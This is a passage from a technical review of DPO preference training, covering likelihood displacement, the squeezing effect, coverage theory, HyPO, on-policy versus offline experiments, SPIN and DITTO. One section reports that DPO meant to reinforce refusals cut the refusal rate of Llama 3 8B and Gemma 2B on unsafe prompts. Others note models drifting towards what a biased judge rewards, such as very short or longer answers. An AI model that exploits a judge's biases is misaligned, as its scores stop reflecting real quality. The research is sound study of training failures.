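For responses longer than one token, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the vectors the model computes at each position of the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score means a more similar pair and, according to their theory, more displacement. To test this, they trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs taken from different points in the ranking by score. Models trained on sets with higher scores lost more probability on the preferred responses, in exactly the predicted order, while those trained on sets with low scores gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict displacement. Pairs with high scores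 often had a rejected response longer than the preferred one.

The most worrying experiment in "Unintentional Unalignment" used DPO to train two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses per request, and a judge model marked refusals as better. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Although training rewarded only refusals, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B.

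Sampling from the model's own distribution didn't prevent displacement, though Razin and colleagues sampled only once, before training, so the pairs matched the model's outputs less well as it changed. Human-labelled pairs with responses from a varied set of models caused no displacement. Keeping only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores also prevented it, and raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term to the loss did. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that displacement is riskier in mathematics, because few responses to a problem are correct and probability that leaves one of them will probably go to a wrong answer.

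### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland offer another account in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025). It concerns what happens when training pushes down a response that the model already considers unlikely. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers $\log\pi(y_l)$ changes the logits as follows:

$$\text{negative: } -\eta\,\big(1-\pi(y_l)\big),\qquad \text{any other response } k\text{: } +\eta\,\pi(k)$$

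A gradient step against a negative raises the logit of every other response in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely one gains most. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the last is the negative. After one step with $\eta=1$, the probabilities are about 0.65, 0.34 and 0.002. The leading token gains about 0.05, nearly all of it from the second token, because the negative had only 0.01 to lose. Many such steps concentrate probability on the responses the model already favours. Ren and Sutherland use this to explain why long DPO runs make even the desired outputs less likely, and suggest that related dynamics explain why models start repeating simple phrases.

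None of this happens in the three-response example, because the upward push on A exactly cancels the other push's effect on C's logit. But language models generate responses one token at a time, so once the two responses diverge, the pushes act on different contexts and their effects no longer cancel.

If the negative is instead the token with probability 0.60, the same step lowers that probability to 0.41 and raises the second token's to 0.58. The update now mainly affects a token the model is likely to produce. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), gives this as a reason why on-policy DPO often outperforms off-policy DPO, because a negative sampled from the model tends to have a high probability under it. The thesis also tests a remedy that needs less compute, which is to extend the SFT data so that the negatives are less unlikely when DPO begins. The probabilities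 of other responses then decay more slowly.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as one effect and traces it to directions in which the loss curves sharply. But in Ren and Sutherland's analysis the dangerous negatives are those the model would hardly ever produce, while in Razin and colleagues' they are those that resemble the positive. Fresh samples help with the first problem and can worsen the second. Pairing a demonstration with a fresh sample should avoid both problems early in training, when the policy's responses differ from the expert's. As the policy learns to imitate the expert, the two responses become more alike and the risk of displacement grows.

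Later work has qualified the squeezing account. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, finds the effect when the negative is "easy", meaning that the model already ranks it far below the positive. The DPO weight should fall to near zero for such pairs but often doesn't shrink enough. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces a similar shift of probability in plain logistic regression, so the shift requires neither DPO nor a language model. It nonetheless argues against weakening all negative updates equally. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's updates into their positive and negative parts over a whole run. On unfamiliar data, the negative part at first works against the positive part but later contributes, so the effect of one step does not reliably predict the effect of thousands.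 The negative part may also be part of why DPO generalizes better than SFT.

### Changing the loss

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point to a flaw in the DPO loss, which can be minimized by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, whatever happens to the chosen response. When they trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell, which means that probability moved to responses outside the pairs.

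A common remedy adds an SFT term that keeps raising the probability of the chosen response. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which uses such a term, the implicit reward of rejected responses fell to −14.2 while that of chosen ones stayed between −0.072 and +0.052. But Cho and colleagues show that at the common settings of β = 0.1 and an SFT weight of 1, the SFT term pushes up the chosen response's probability at least ten times as strongly as the DPO term does, and the imbalance grows as the DPO weight shrinks. In their small test, the chosen probability approached 100% and the model moved far from the reference.

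Bounded-DPO, an alternative to DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's. Lowering the policy's probability for the rejected response can then reduce the loss only by a limited amount, and any further reduction has to come from raising the probability of the preferred response. On an instruction-following test, Bounded-DPO scored 27.2 against DPO's 25.3 with the small Qwen model, and 74.3 against 72.7 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Each figure comes from a single training run.

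*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. It proves that the penalty must meet a certain condition to resist displacement, but not that meeting the condition is enough. There is little evidence that new losses help in general. According to *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Li (2026) compared 20 DPO variants and found that none beat the original after correction for multiple comparisons.

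### Global and local coverage

All these remedies still measure the policy only on the responses in the dataset. Song and colleagues ask how much of the space of responses the data must cover for that to be safe. They assume that the candidates come from the reference model. Global coverage then means that some finite number $C_{\text{glo}}$ satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}$$

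for every prompt, every response and every possible policy. One possible policy always gives the same response, so the reference model must assign each response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. A single reply of 50 tokens, each with probability one half, would already require a $C_{\text{glo}}$ of about $10^{15}$.

Local coverage requires such a bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model. If the reference model gives some response with probability 0.001, a policy that always gives it has a probability ratio of 1,000. A policy whose KL divergence is at most 1 can give that response at most about 22% of the time, a ratio of about 220. Policies that use responses the reference model never gives have infinite KL divergence, so local coverage excludes them.

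Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage. Their counterexample again has three responses, of which the reference model produces only the first two. Suppose DPO learns implicit rewards for these two that are slightly too low, by the same amount. Both responses then lose a little probability to the third, which never appears in the loss. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the rewards gives the third response about 9.5% of the probability. Because the reference model never produces that response, the policy's KL penalty is infinite, which makes the policy as bad as possible under the objective that DPO is supposed to optimize.

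RLHF avoids this because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so a policy that starts to give the third response incurs the penalty. Song and colleagues prove that local coverage is enough for RLHF if the learned rewards are bounded, since an infinite reward for the third response would outweigh any penalty. Developers routinely clip or normalize rewards, but nothing comparable limits DPO's implicit rewards. The local coverage bound can still be enormous, because a modest KL divergence permits very large probability ratios on rare responses.

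In this comparison, RLHF learns its reward model from the same fixed preference data that DPO uses. Its advantage in the proof comes from sampling new responses, which are not given new preference labels.

### Unlabelled samples as a restraint

Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), Song and colleagues' own method, adds this advantage to DPO. Each training step takes a batch of fixed pairs and computes the DPO loss. It then samples responses from the current policy and uses them to estimate the KL divergence from the reference model. The update minimizes

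$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. No judge or reward model is involved.

In the three-response example, the probability of C rose from 0.39 in the reference model to 0.61 after one step. HyPO would often sample C, and its KL term would push that probability back down. However, the KL term only pulls towards the reference model, in which C was already a frequent bad answer. Using C as a negative against the demonstration can push its probability below 0.39.

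Song and colleagues tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

On general chat with Llama 3 8B Instruct, HyPO won 30.7% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, and DPO won 28.4%. On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO still trailed PPO on summaries, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that coverage is only part of the explanation. They suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better.

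### Coverage that improves during training

HyPO does not change the preference data. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse training that adds new comparisons in each round. They represent every response by a feature vector and every policy by a weight vector $\theta$, so learning means finding the weights $\theta^*$ of the ideal policy. Their coverage number $C$ compares how much the features vary among the ideal policy's responses with how much they vary among the sampled responses. It is large if the sampled responses vary much less than the ideal policy's responses in some direction.

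Their first result is a lower bound. Suppose every pair comes from the initial policy, at a distance of up to $R$ from the ideal one. In the worst case, any method that learns from these comparisons, DPO included, needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

pairs to bring the error in the weights down to $\varepsilon$. If the responses come from a different model, that model's coverage replaces $C(R)$, so data from a well-chosen source can be much better.

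In each round of on-policy DPO, a judge labels new pairs from the current policy, and the initial policy remains the reference model. If $r_k$ is the bound on the error after round $k$ and $n$ the number of pairs per round, then

$$r_{k+1}^2\;\propto\;\frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

A policy closer to the ideal policy generates responses that cover the ideal policy better, so $C(r_k)$ falls along with $r_k$. This makes the next batch more informative, and the error shrinks again. With batches larger than about $C(R)$, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. This result does not require deliberate exploration of unusual responses.

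The number of rounds grows only with $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ this is about 4.6, whereas $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 10,000, ignoring constants. These factors multiply only the coverage term, however. On-policy DPO needs in total about

$$\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C(R)\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

pairs, and the first term still contains $1/\varepsilon^2$. Take $R=5$, $C(R)=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. The offline bound is then 10 million pairs. The on-policy total is 250,000, because the first term dominates, so the saving is 40-fold and not 2,000-fold. It grows as the initial coverage gets worse.

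The theorem also rests on strong assumptions. Preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and policies must depend on known features through a linear softmax. The ideal policy must be one of those policies, and its responses must vary in every direction of the feature space. The judge's labels must follow the true preference probabilities. If the judge is biased, training converges on the judge's preferences instead.

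The result also requires both responses in each pair to come from the current policy, so it doesn't directly cover training that pairs demonstrations with policy samples. Fresh negatives follow the policy as it changes, as in Kim and colleagues' argument, but the positives don't, and the winner isn't drawn from a Bradley-Terry model.

On-policy DPO, like any method that samples only from the initial policy at the start, needs roughly $C(R)$ comparisons before it learns much, because good responses may be too rare to appear sooner. For example, a policy that gives answer A with probability 0.01 produces it about once in 100 attempts, and a judge can't prefer A until it appears. Demonstrations might avoid this delay, because an expert can put A into the first pair.

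Kim and colleagues also show that choosing offline data carefully can remove the dependence on coverage. They compute a fixed distribution over prompts and responses, called a preferential optimal design, that keeps the worst-case uncertainty about any response low. Half of each batch comes from this design and half from the current policy. Two rounds are then enough, each with about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, where $d$ is the number of features, and there is no coverage term. The method resembles Liu and colleagues' approach of adding comparisons where a dataset is weakest, except that Kim and colleagues compute the design before any training.

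The slow rate for offline learning thus comes from taking every pair from a poor initial policy, and old data aren't necessarily bad. The design would be hard to build for a real language model because it requires features that capture everything relevant about a response, a separate optimization for every prompt, and a judge who can reliably compare whatever responses the design selects, including ones that no person or model would normally write.

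## Experiments comparing fixed pairs with freshly sampled ones

Kim and colleagues' theorem predicts that a policy improves faster when trained on new comparisons between its own responses than on pairs generated by its initial model. Researchers usually test this by having a judge rank the policy's responses and varying when the policy generates them.

Freshly sampled pairs could help for several reasons. Their negatives come from the policy's current mistakes, and their positives are also likely to be better because the policy has improved. A run that keeps sampling may see more distinct pairs than one that reuses a dataset, and the judge evaluates responses generated during training. To isolate the effect of freshness, an experiment needs to use the same starting model, prompts, judge and number of distinct pairs in both runs.

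In several of these experiments, the fixed, or "offline", pairs are samples that the model itself generated just before training. These experiments therefore compare old and new samples from one model, which is a narrower test than comparing new samples with a public dataset such as UltraFeedback.

### The 2024 experiments

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to generate two responses at each training step and a larger version to choose between them. Their offline runs used existing datasets in which people had ranked responses from other models. On summaries of Reddit posts, human raters preferred the online version over the offline one about two-thirds of the time, averaged over DPO and two similar losses. Raters who compared online DPO with the SFT model and two versions trained by reinforcement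 learning chose online DPO 58% of the time. Going online changed the source of the responses, the source of the labels and the timing of both, so we can't tell from these results which change helped.

Tang and colleagues tried to rule out some of these explanations. On four tasks, their online policies won more comparisons than offline policies at the same KL divergence from the reference model. They then saved the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them as a fixed dataset. The new policy still did worse than the online run despite using the same data. After shuffling, the pairs no longer matched the policy's stage of training. Offline policies were better at telling good responses from bad ones but worse at generating good ones. Larger models didn't close the performance gap between online and offline training.

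In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of fresh sampling from that of lowering the probability of negatives, using small artificial problems and language models. Both methods helped, and they worked well together. Fresh sampling mattered most when the starting model rarely produced the best responses. If good responses were already common, fixed data could do nearly as well.

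### Refreshing the samples at different intervals

Lanchantin and colleagues ran the most direct test of the effect of fresh samples by varying how often they updated the copy of the model that generates responses to match the policy being trained. They sampled the offline pairs from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the policy's starting point, and used the same judge to rank the pairs in every run.

The chat experiment used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the open reward model Athene-RM-8B as the judge. Training lasted up to 1,500 updates of 32 prompts each, or about 48 passes over the prompts. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. GPT-4 and GPT-4o each served as the evaluator.

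| When the sampling copy received new weights | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Never (offline) | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Every 10 updates | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 updates | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Every update (online) | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |

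The paper's main table appears to swap its two middle columns, because the paper's other results give the starting model 32.0% on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o. The order above corrects this. With that correction, the online model's average score across the two evaluators is about 58% higher than the offline model's on AlpacaEval and 44% higher on Arena-Hard, close to the published increases of 56.6% and 45.6%.

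Offline training achieved just under half of the online gain on three of the four measures and about a quarter on the fourth. Refreshing the samples every 10 updates, which cover roughly a third of the prompts, usually worked about as well as refreshing them every update. The exception was Arena-Hard with GPT-4o, where the 10-update interval scored seven points lower. An interval of 100 updates, about three passes over the prompts, made this chat training too unstable to use.

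It's less clear whether the offline run saw as many distinct responses. The experimenters describe offline DPO as training on responses generated beforehand. But they tracked the offline run's samples during training, which suggests the frozen copy kept generating new ones. If so, the runs differed in how stale their pairs were, not in how many distinct pairs they had.

The mathematics experiment isolates the effect of fresh sampling less well, because the online and semi-online DPO runs updated the reference model along with the sampling copy, while the offline run kept its reference model fixed. A program checked the answers. On Math500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline training and 58.7% with online training. A semi-online run that refreshed both models only every 100 updates reached 58.9%. The differences among the online and semi-online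 runs are within the error margins, but their lead over the offline run could come partly from the updated reference model.

Fresh sampling also caused problems. In an online mathematics run with a fixed reference model, responses became very short and validation scores fell. Short answers were more often correct at the start, so training had favored them. In chat, responses grew longer because the reward model tended to give longer ones higher scores. The policy's choice of tokens also became much less varied in the online and semi-online mathematics runs, and adding a reward for variety didn't reliably prevent this.

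### New rounds against repeated passes

Kim and colleagues compared training on freshly sampled pairs with training on fixed ones for the same number of passes. In their Reddit summarization experiment, the policy was a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model ranked two responses per prompt. The on-policy run generated a new dataset in each of five rounds, while the fixed run made five passes over the first round's dataset. They repeated the experiment five times and used GPT-5 mini to compare the summaries with those of the SFT model. The on-policy run improved substantially, but the fixed run levelled off early and even deteriorated after its first pass.

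The fixed pairs came from the same model and judge as the first fresh ones, so this comparison is better controlled than that of Guo and colleagues. However, the fresh run used five times as many distinct pairs. Separating the effect of freshness from that of repetition would require a third run that sampled a new dataset in every round, but always from the starting model.

Their chat experiment has the same limitation. It used Llama 3 8B Instruct, prompts from UltraFeedback and the ArmoRM reward model. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 32.0% to 41.3% after three passes over fixed pairs. The on-policy run reached 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three. Fixed pairs gave about 70% of the on-policy run's final improvement, far more than in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiment, where a run could go through its prompts up to 48 times. Staleness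 may matter less in short runs, because the policy has less time to move away from its starting point.

The on-policy run's advantage did not carry over to general ability. On six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the final on-policy model led on three and the fixed-pair model led on the other three, though one of those leads was only 0.01 points.

Two other losses gained more from fresh samples. One uses the reward model's scores to set a probability that each response is better, instead of picking a winner. It reached 44.0% with fresh samples and 36.5% with fixed ones. The other, REBEL, trains the policy so that changes in its log-probabilities match differences in reward. On-policy REBEL peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, while five passes over fixed data gave 33.9%.

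REBEL's decline fits Kim and colleagues' prediction. REBEL measures changes from the previous round's policy, so each round applies the same reward again. If one round makes the better of two responses 2.7 times as likely relative to the other, five rounds make it about 143 times as likely. The policy then concentrates on a few high-scoring responses. A version that subtracts the reward already learned kept improving through round five and reached 44.1%.

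They conclude that on-policy DPO should also keep the original reference model. In the mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, however, updating the reference model prevented a collapse. The experiments differ in task, loss and judge, so they don't establish a general rule.

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,000 mathematics problems for six rounds, using repeated sampling to pair correct with incorrect answers. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 32.0% to 48.2%. Two models trained with reinforcement learning on the same number of problems scored 47.7% and 48.8%. The experiment included no run with fixed pairs, so it doesn't measure the benefit of sampling fresh pairs.

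Each round took 2 to 2.5 hours to sample and an hour to train on four A800 GPUs, so all six rounds took 18 to 21 hours. Sampling once and training for six passes would have taken about 8 hours, so sampling new data each round more than doubled the time. It still used less compute than one of the reinforcement learning runs, which took a day and a half on 32 faster H100 GPUs.

### When pairs from another source do better

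Fresh sampling is less useful if the model can't yet write good answers. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) compared dataset pairs with the model's own samples across two models, two datasets and four losses, including DPO. They generated the samples once, before training, so the experiment tests the source of the pairs and not the effect of sampling new ones during training.

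In Magpie-Air, both responses in each pair come from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which is stronger than the two models they trained. They consider UltraFeedback much lower in quality. For each dataset, they trained with and without an initial round of SFT on the chosen responses. The table gives DPO's ArmoRM scores on test prompts, where higher is better. "Own samples" means each pair consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring of six responses.

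| Model and dataset | Before training | Dataset pairs | Own samples | SFT, then dataset pairs | SFT, then own samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 0.152 | 0.190 | 0.176 | 0.194 | 0.190 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 0.160 | 0.178 | 0.182 | 0.190 | 0.189 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.129 | 0.145 | 0.149 | 0.144 | 0.145 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.135 | 0.138 | 0.148 | 0.142 | 0.148 |

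Which kind of pair produced the best model depended mostly on the quality of the dataset. On Magpie-Air, dataset pairs were best in seven of the eight combinations of model and loss, while on UltraFeedback the model's own samples were best in seven of eight. The UltraFeedback comparison is slightly biased toward the model's own samples, because ArmoRM both labelled them and scored the final models, while GPT-4 labelled the dataset pairs. The Magpie-Air comparison doesn't have this bias, because ArmoRM labelled both kinds of pair.

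After SFT on the stronger model's answers, training Llama on its own samples gave 0.190 on Magpie-Air instead of 0.176, almost as good as training on the dataset pairs. The stronger model's answers seem to have been useful mainly because they helped Llama produce better candidates.

The result also depended on the strength of the KL penalty. With the paper's own loss and a strong penalty (β = 0.1), training on Llama's own samples worked better than training on the Magpie-Air pairs, but with a weak penalty (β = 0.003), the Magpie-Air pairs gave the best results overall. Matrenok and colleagues warn that combining a weak penalty with data from elsewhere can do well on a narrow test but would probably be unstable in a large training pipeline. Papers that tune for such a test may therefore make offline training look better than it would be in practice.

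### Offline training of research agents

Sampling is much more expensive when a response involves using the web. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained research agents, which answer a question through a long series of searches, page visits and reasoning steps. They argue that such agents don't need online reinforcement learning.

OffSeeker first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by SFT on about 33,000 successful attempts, mostly by stronger models. This model then made several attempts at each question, and a language model scored them. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave about 21,000 preference pairs for DPO. These pairs were offline, but they came from the same model that DPO then trained. OffSeeker therefore shows that one round of the model's own samples can help, but it doesn't show that the source of the samples is unimportant.

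DPO raised the score on all six tests by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The DPO-trained model scored 26.6% on BrowseComp-ZH, a test of difficult web searches in Chinese. WebSailor-32B, a larger agent trained with online reinforcement learning, scored 25.5%. But WebExplorer-8B, which was also trained online and is similar in size to the DPO-trained model, beat that model on three of the six tests.

Finished agents differ in data and starting model as well as training method, so comparing each agent's scores before and after a training stage is more informative, though still not a controlled test. On BrowseComp-ZH, offline DPO improved OffSeeker from 24.2% to 26.6%. Online reinforcement learning produced a much larger gain in WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, which rose from 28.3% to 44.1%, but DeepDive-9B fell slightly after online training, from 15.7% to 15.1%.

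The argument about cost is stronger. Zhou and colleagues ran 50 steps of GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter agent, which took roughly a day at 20 to 30 minutes per step, and paid about $350 for web searches. They estimate search costs of more than $2,900 for WebExplorer and $4,300 for DeepDive, and list their own search cost as zero.

That zero leaves out the searches needed to create the dataset. At the paper's assumed price of $1 per 1,000 searches, 33,000 attempts with about 11 tool calls each would cost up to $370, not counting discarded attempts and those made for DPO. Other developers save money because they can train on the published attempts without paying for the searches again.

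### Separating the possible causes

More data doesn't seem to explain the whole gain from fresh sampling. When Tang and colleagues trained on the same pairs as in their online run, but shuffled, the results were worse. In mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues paired every correct response with every incorrect one, instead of choosing one of each at random, and found no substantial difference. Extra pairs from the same set of responses therefore add little, although a larger set of responses might still help.

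The judge's effect is harder to control for, even if both runs use the same judge, because a fixed run uses only its judgments of early responses, while a fresh run keeps collecting judgments of new ones. In another experiment by Tu and colleagues, a Qwen model's average score rose from 56.7% to 62.7% in the first round and to 65.8% by the third. They also updated the reward model each round with labels from a stronger language model, DeepSeek-V3. Fresher responses, a better judge or more training could each have produced the later gains.

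Frequent sampling improves what the judge rewards, but other abilities can deteriorate. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model online for chat alone, with Athene-RM-8B as the judge, its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics together, with a program checking the mathematics, raised accuracy to 57.3% and kept the improvement in chat.

Their chat experiment and the shuffled-data test of Tang and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of fresh samples. Neither isolates the effect of fresh *negatives*, because new samples replace both responses in a pair. As the policy improves, the best of its new responses becomes a better example to follow, and that alone could raise the scores.

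In Lanchantin and colleagues' online and semi-online mathematics runs, the chosen responses lost little probability, and adding an SFT term to protect them didn't help. This fits the squeezing account, in which lowering the probability of responses that the policy rarely produces does the most harm. But the chosen responses were also fresh, so the result can't show that fresh negatives were responsible.

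A cleaner test keeps the positives fixed and refreshes only the negatives. Training on demonstrations makes this possible. The paper on DITTO, a method that pairs a user's own examples with the model's samples, includes such a test.

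## Training on demonstrations against the model's own responses

Training on demonstrations against the policy's own samples assumes that the expert's response is better, so it needs only the data that developers already collect for SFT.

### The basic loop

One round has four steps:

1. Take a set of prompts, each with a demonstration.
2. Sample one or more responses to every prompt from the current policy.
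3. Pair each sample with the demonstration for the same prompt, and label the demonstration as better.
4. Train the policy on these pairs with a pairwise loss such as DPO's.

The next round returns to step 2 with the updated policy.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced this loop for language models, under the name SPIN, in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. One of their prompts asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration is a disclaimer about having no current data, followed by the claim that buses have historically been the most popular choice. In the first round, the model answers that 55% of commuters drive, 23% use public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk, but it may well have made these figures up. Training on this pair makes the model more likely to give the cautious answer and less likely to give the percentages.

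After that round, the model answers that it has no access to the latest statistics, names public transport as the most popular choice and adds remarks about cycling, cars and taxis. This answer becomes the negative for the second round. It is longer than the demonstration and less specific about buses, but otherwise similar. Training with the old negative would have continued to penalize percentages that the model no longer gave.

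Some errors take more than one round of training to correct. One prompt gives two addresses in Bonn and asks whether they are the same place. The original model wrongly answers yes. After one round, it still answers yes and adds an unsupported story about an institute that moved and changed its name. It answers correctly after the second round.

### SPIN's objective and stopping point

Chen and colleagues describe each round as a game. The old model tries to write like the expert, and the new model learns to tell the two apart. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) connects this game to an older family of imitation methods. In round $t$, the old policy $\pi_t$ generates a response $y'$, and the new policy $\pi_\theta$ minimizes

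$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{data}},\;y'\sim\pi_t}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the expert's responses. This is the DPO loss with $\pi_t$ as both the source of the negatives and the reference model. At the end of the round, the trained policy replaces $\pi_t$ in both roles.

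The goal is a score that is high for the expert's responses and low for the old policy's. The derivation doesn't use the Bradley-Terry model, and many decreasing, convex loss functions would work. Chen and colleagues rejected a linear loss because training could reduce it without limit by driving the score of the model's responses towards minus infinity.

If the policy's responses have the same distribution as the expert's, further training cannot lower the loss. In any pair of responses, either one is then equally likely to be the expert's, so a change that lowers the loss for one ordering raises it at least as much for the reverse. Chen and colleagues also prove that if the distributions differ, the loss can still be lowered for some value of β.

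They also work out where a round would end if training reached the exact minimum:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At β = 1, the policy would match the expert after one round, which would also minimize SFT's loss. Suppose the expert gives one of two answers 80% of the time and the policy gives it 50% of the time. At β = 2, the policy would move to 67% after one round and 74% after two, and would keep approaching 80%. At β = 0.1, the setting in most SPIN rounds, it would jump to more than 99.99% and then swing even further the other way. By this formula, the rounds converge only if β is above 0.5. The actual runs probably avoided these swings because they used a very low learning rate and stopped each round well before the minimum. Chen and colleagues raised β to 5 in the last round to keep training stable.

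### SPIN's results

Chen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that Hugging Face had already fine-tuned on the UltraChat200k dataset. They took 50,000 prompts and demonstrations from the same dataset. OpenAI's models wrote the UltraChat dialogues, so the expert was a stronger model, although Chen and colleagues call the demonstrations human. They made two passes over the pairs in each round. From the second round on, half of the negatives came from the round before.

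The table gives the MT-Bench score, the average over six other standard tests, and the scores on three of them: GSM8K (school mathematics), TruthfulQA (resisting common misconceptions) and MMLU (general knowledge).

| Model | Six-test average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 5.94 |
| One more pass of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 | not given |
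| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 6.78 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | not given |
| DPO on about 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 | not given |

SPIN overtook DPO in the second round without using GPT-4's preference labels. Mathematics and TruthfulQA account for more than three-quarters of the rise in the average score, while MMLU fell slightly. The four rounds took 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs, including about 6 hours to generate the responses.

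The size of the MT-Bench gain depends on the baseline. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NeMo-Aligner*, cite a score of 6.64 for a closely related Mistral model trained by SFT on UltraChat, which would reduce SPIN's lead to 0.14. But when they ran SPIN themselves, starting from Mistral without SFT, they reached 7.04 after one round on 50,000 examples. Because they also changed the optimizer, this result doesn't show that skipping SFT is better.

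The gains shrank from 2.66 points in the first round to 0.19 in the fourth. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of demonstrations "inherently imposes a ceiling" on the model. This loss gives the policy no signal to write better than the expert. Chen and colleagues suggest a target that changes during training to get past this limit.

### DITTO: learning from a few examples

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization), a method designed to work with fewer than ten demonstrations. This suits tasks such as getting a chatbot to write emails in a user's own style, for which the user won't supply 50,000 demonstrations.

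DITTO begins with a short round of SFT on the demonstrations, which stops before the model memorizes them. The resulting model serves as both the first policy and the frozen reference model. In the main experiments, the policy trained on pairs for 40 steps, generating ten new responses per demonstration before each set of ten steps. DITTO ranks the demonstrations first, then the current policy's samples, then those of earlier policies from newest to oldest.

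Each training batch draws three kinds of pairs from this ranking:

- 70% pair a demonstration with a sample from the current policy.
- 20% pair a demonstration with a sample from an earlier policy ("replay").
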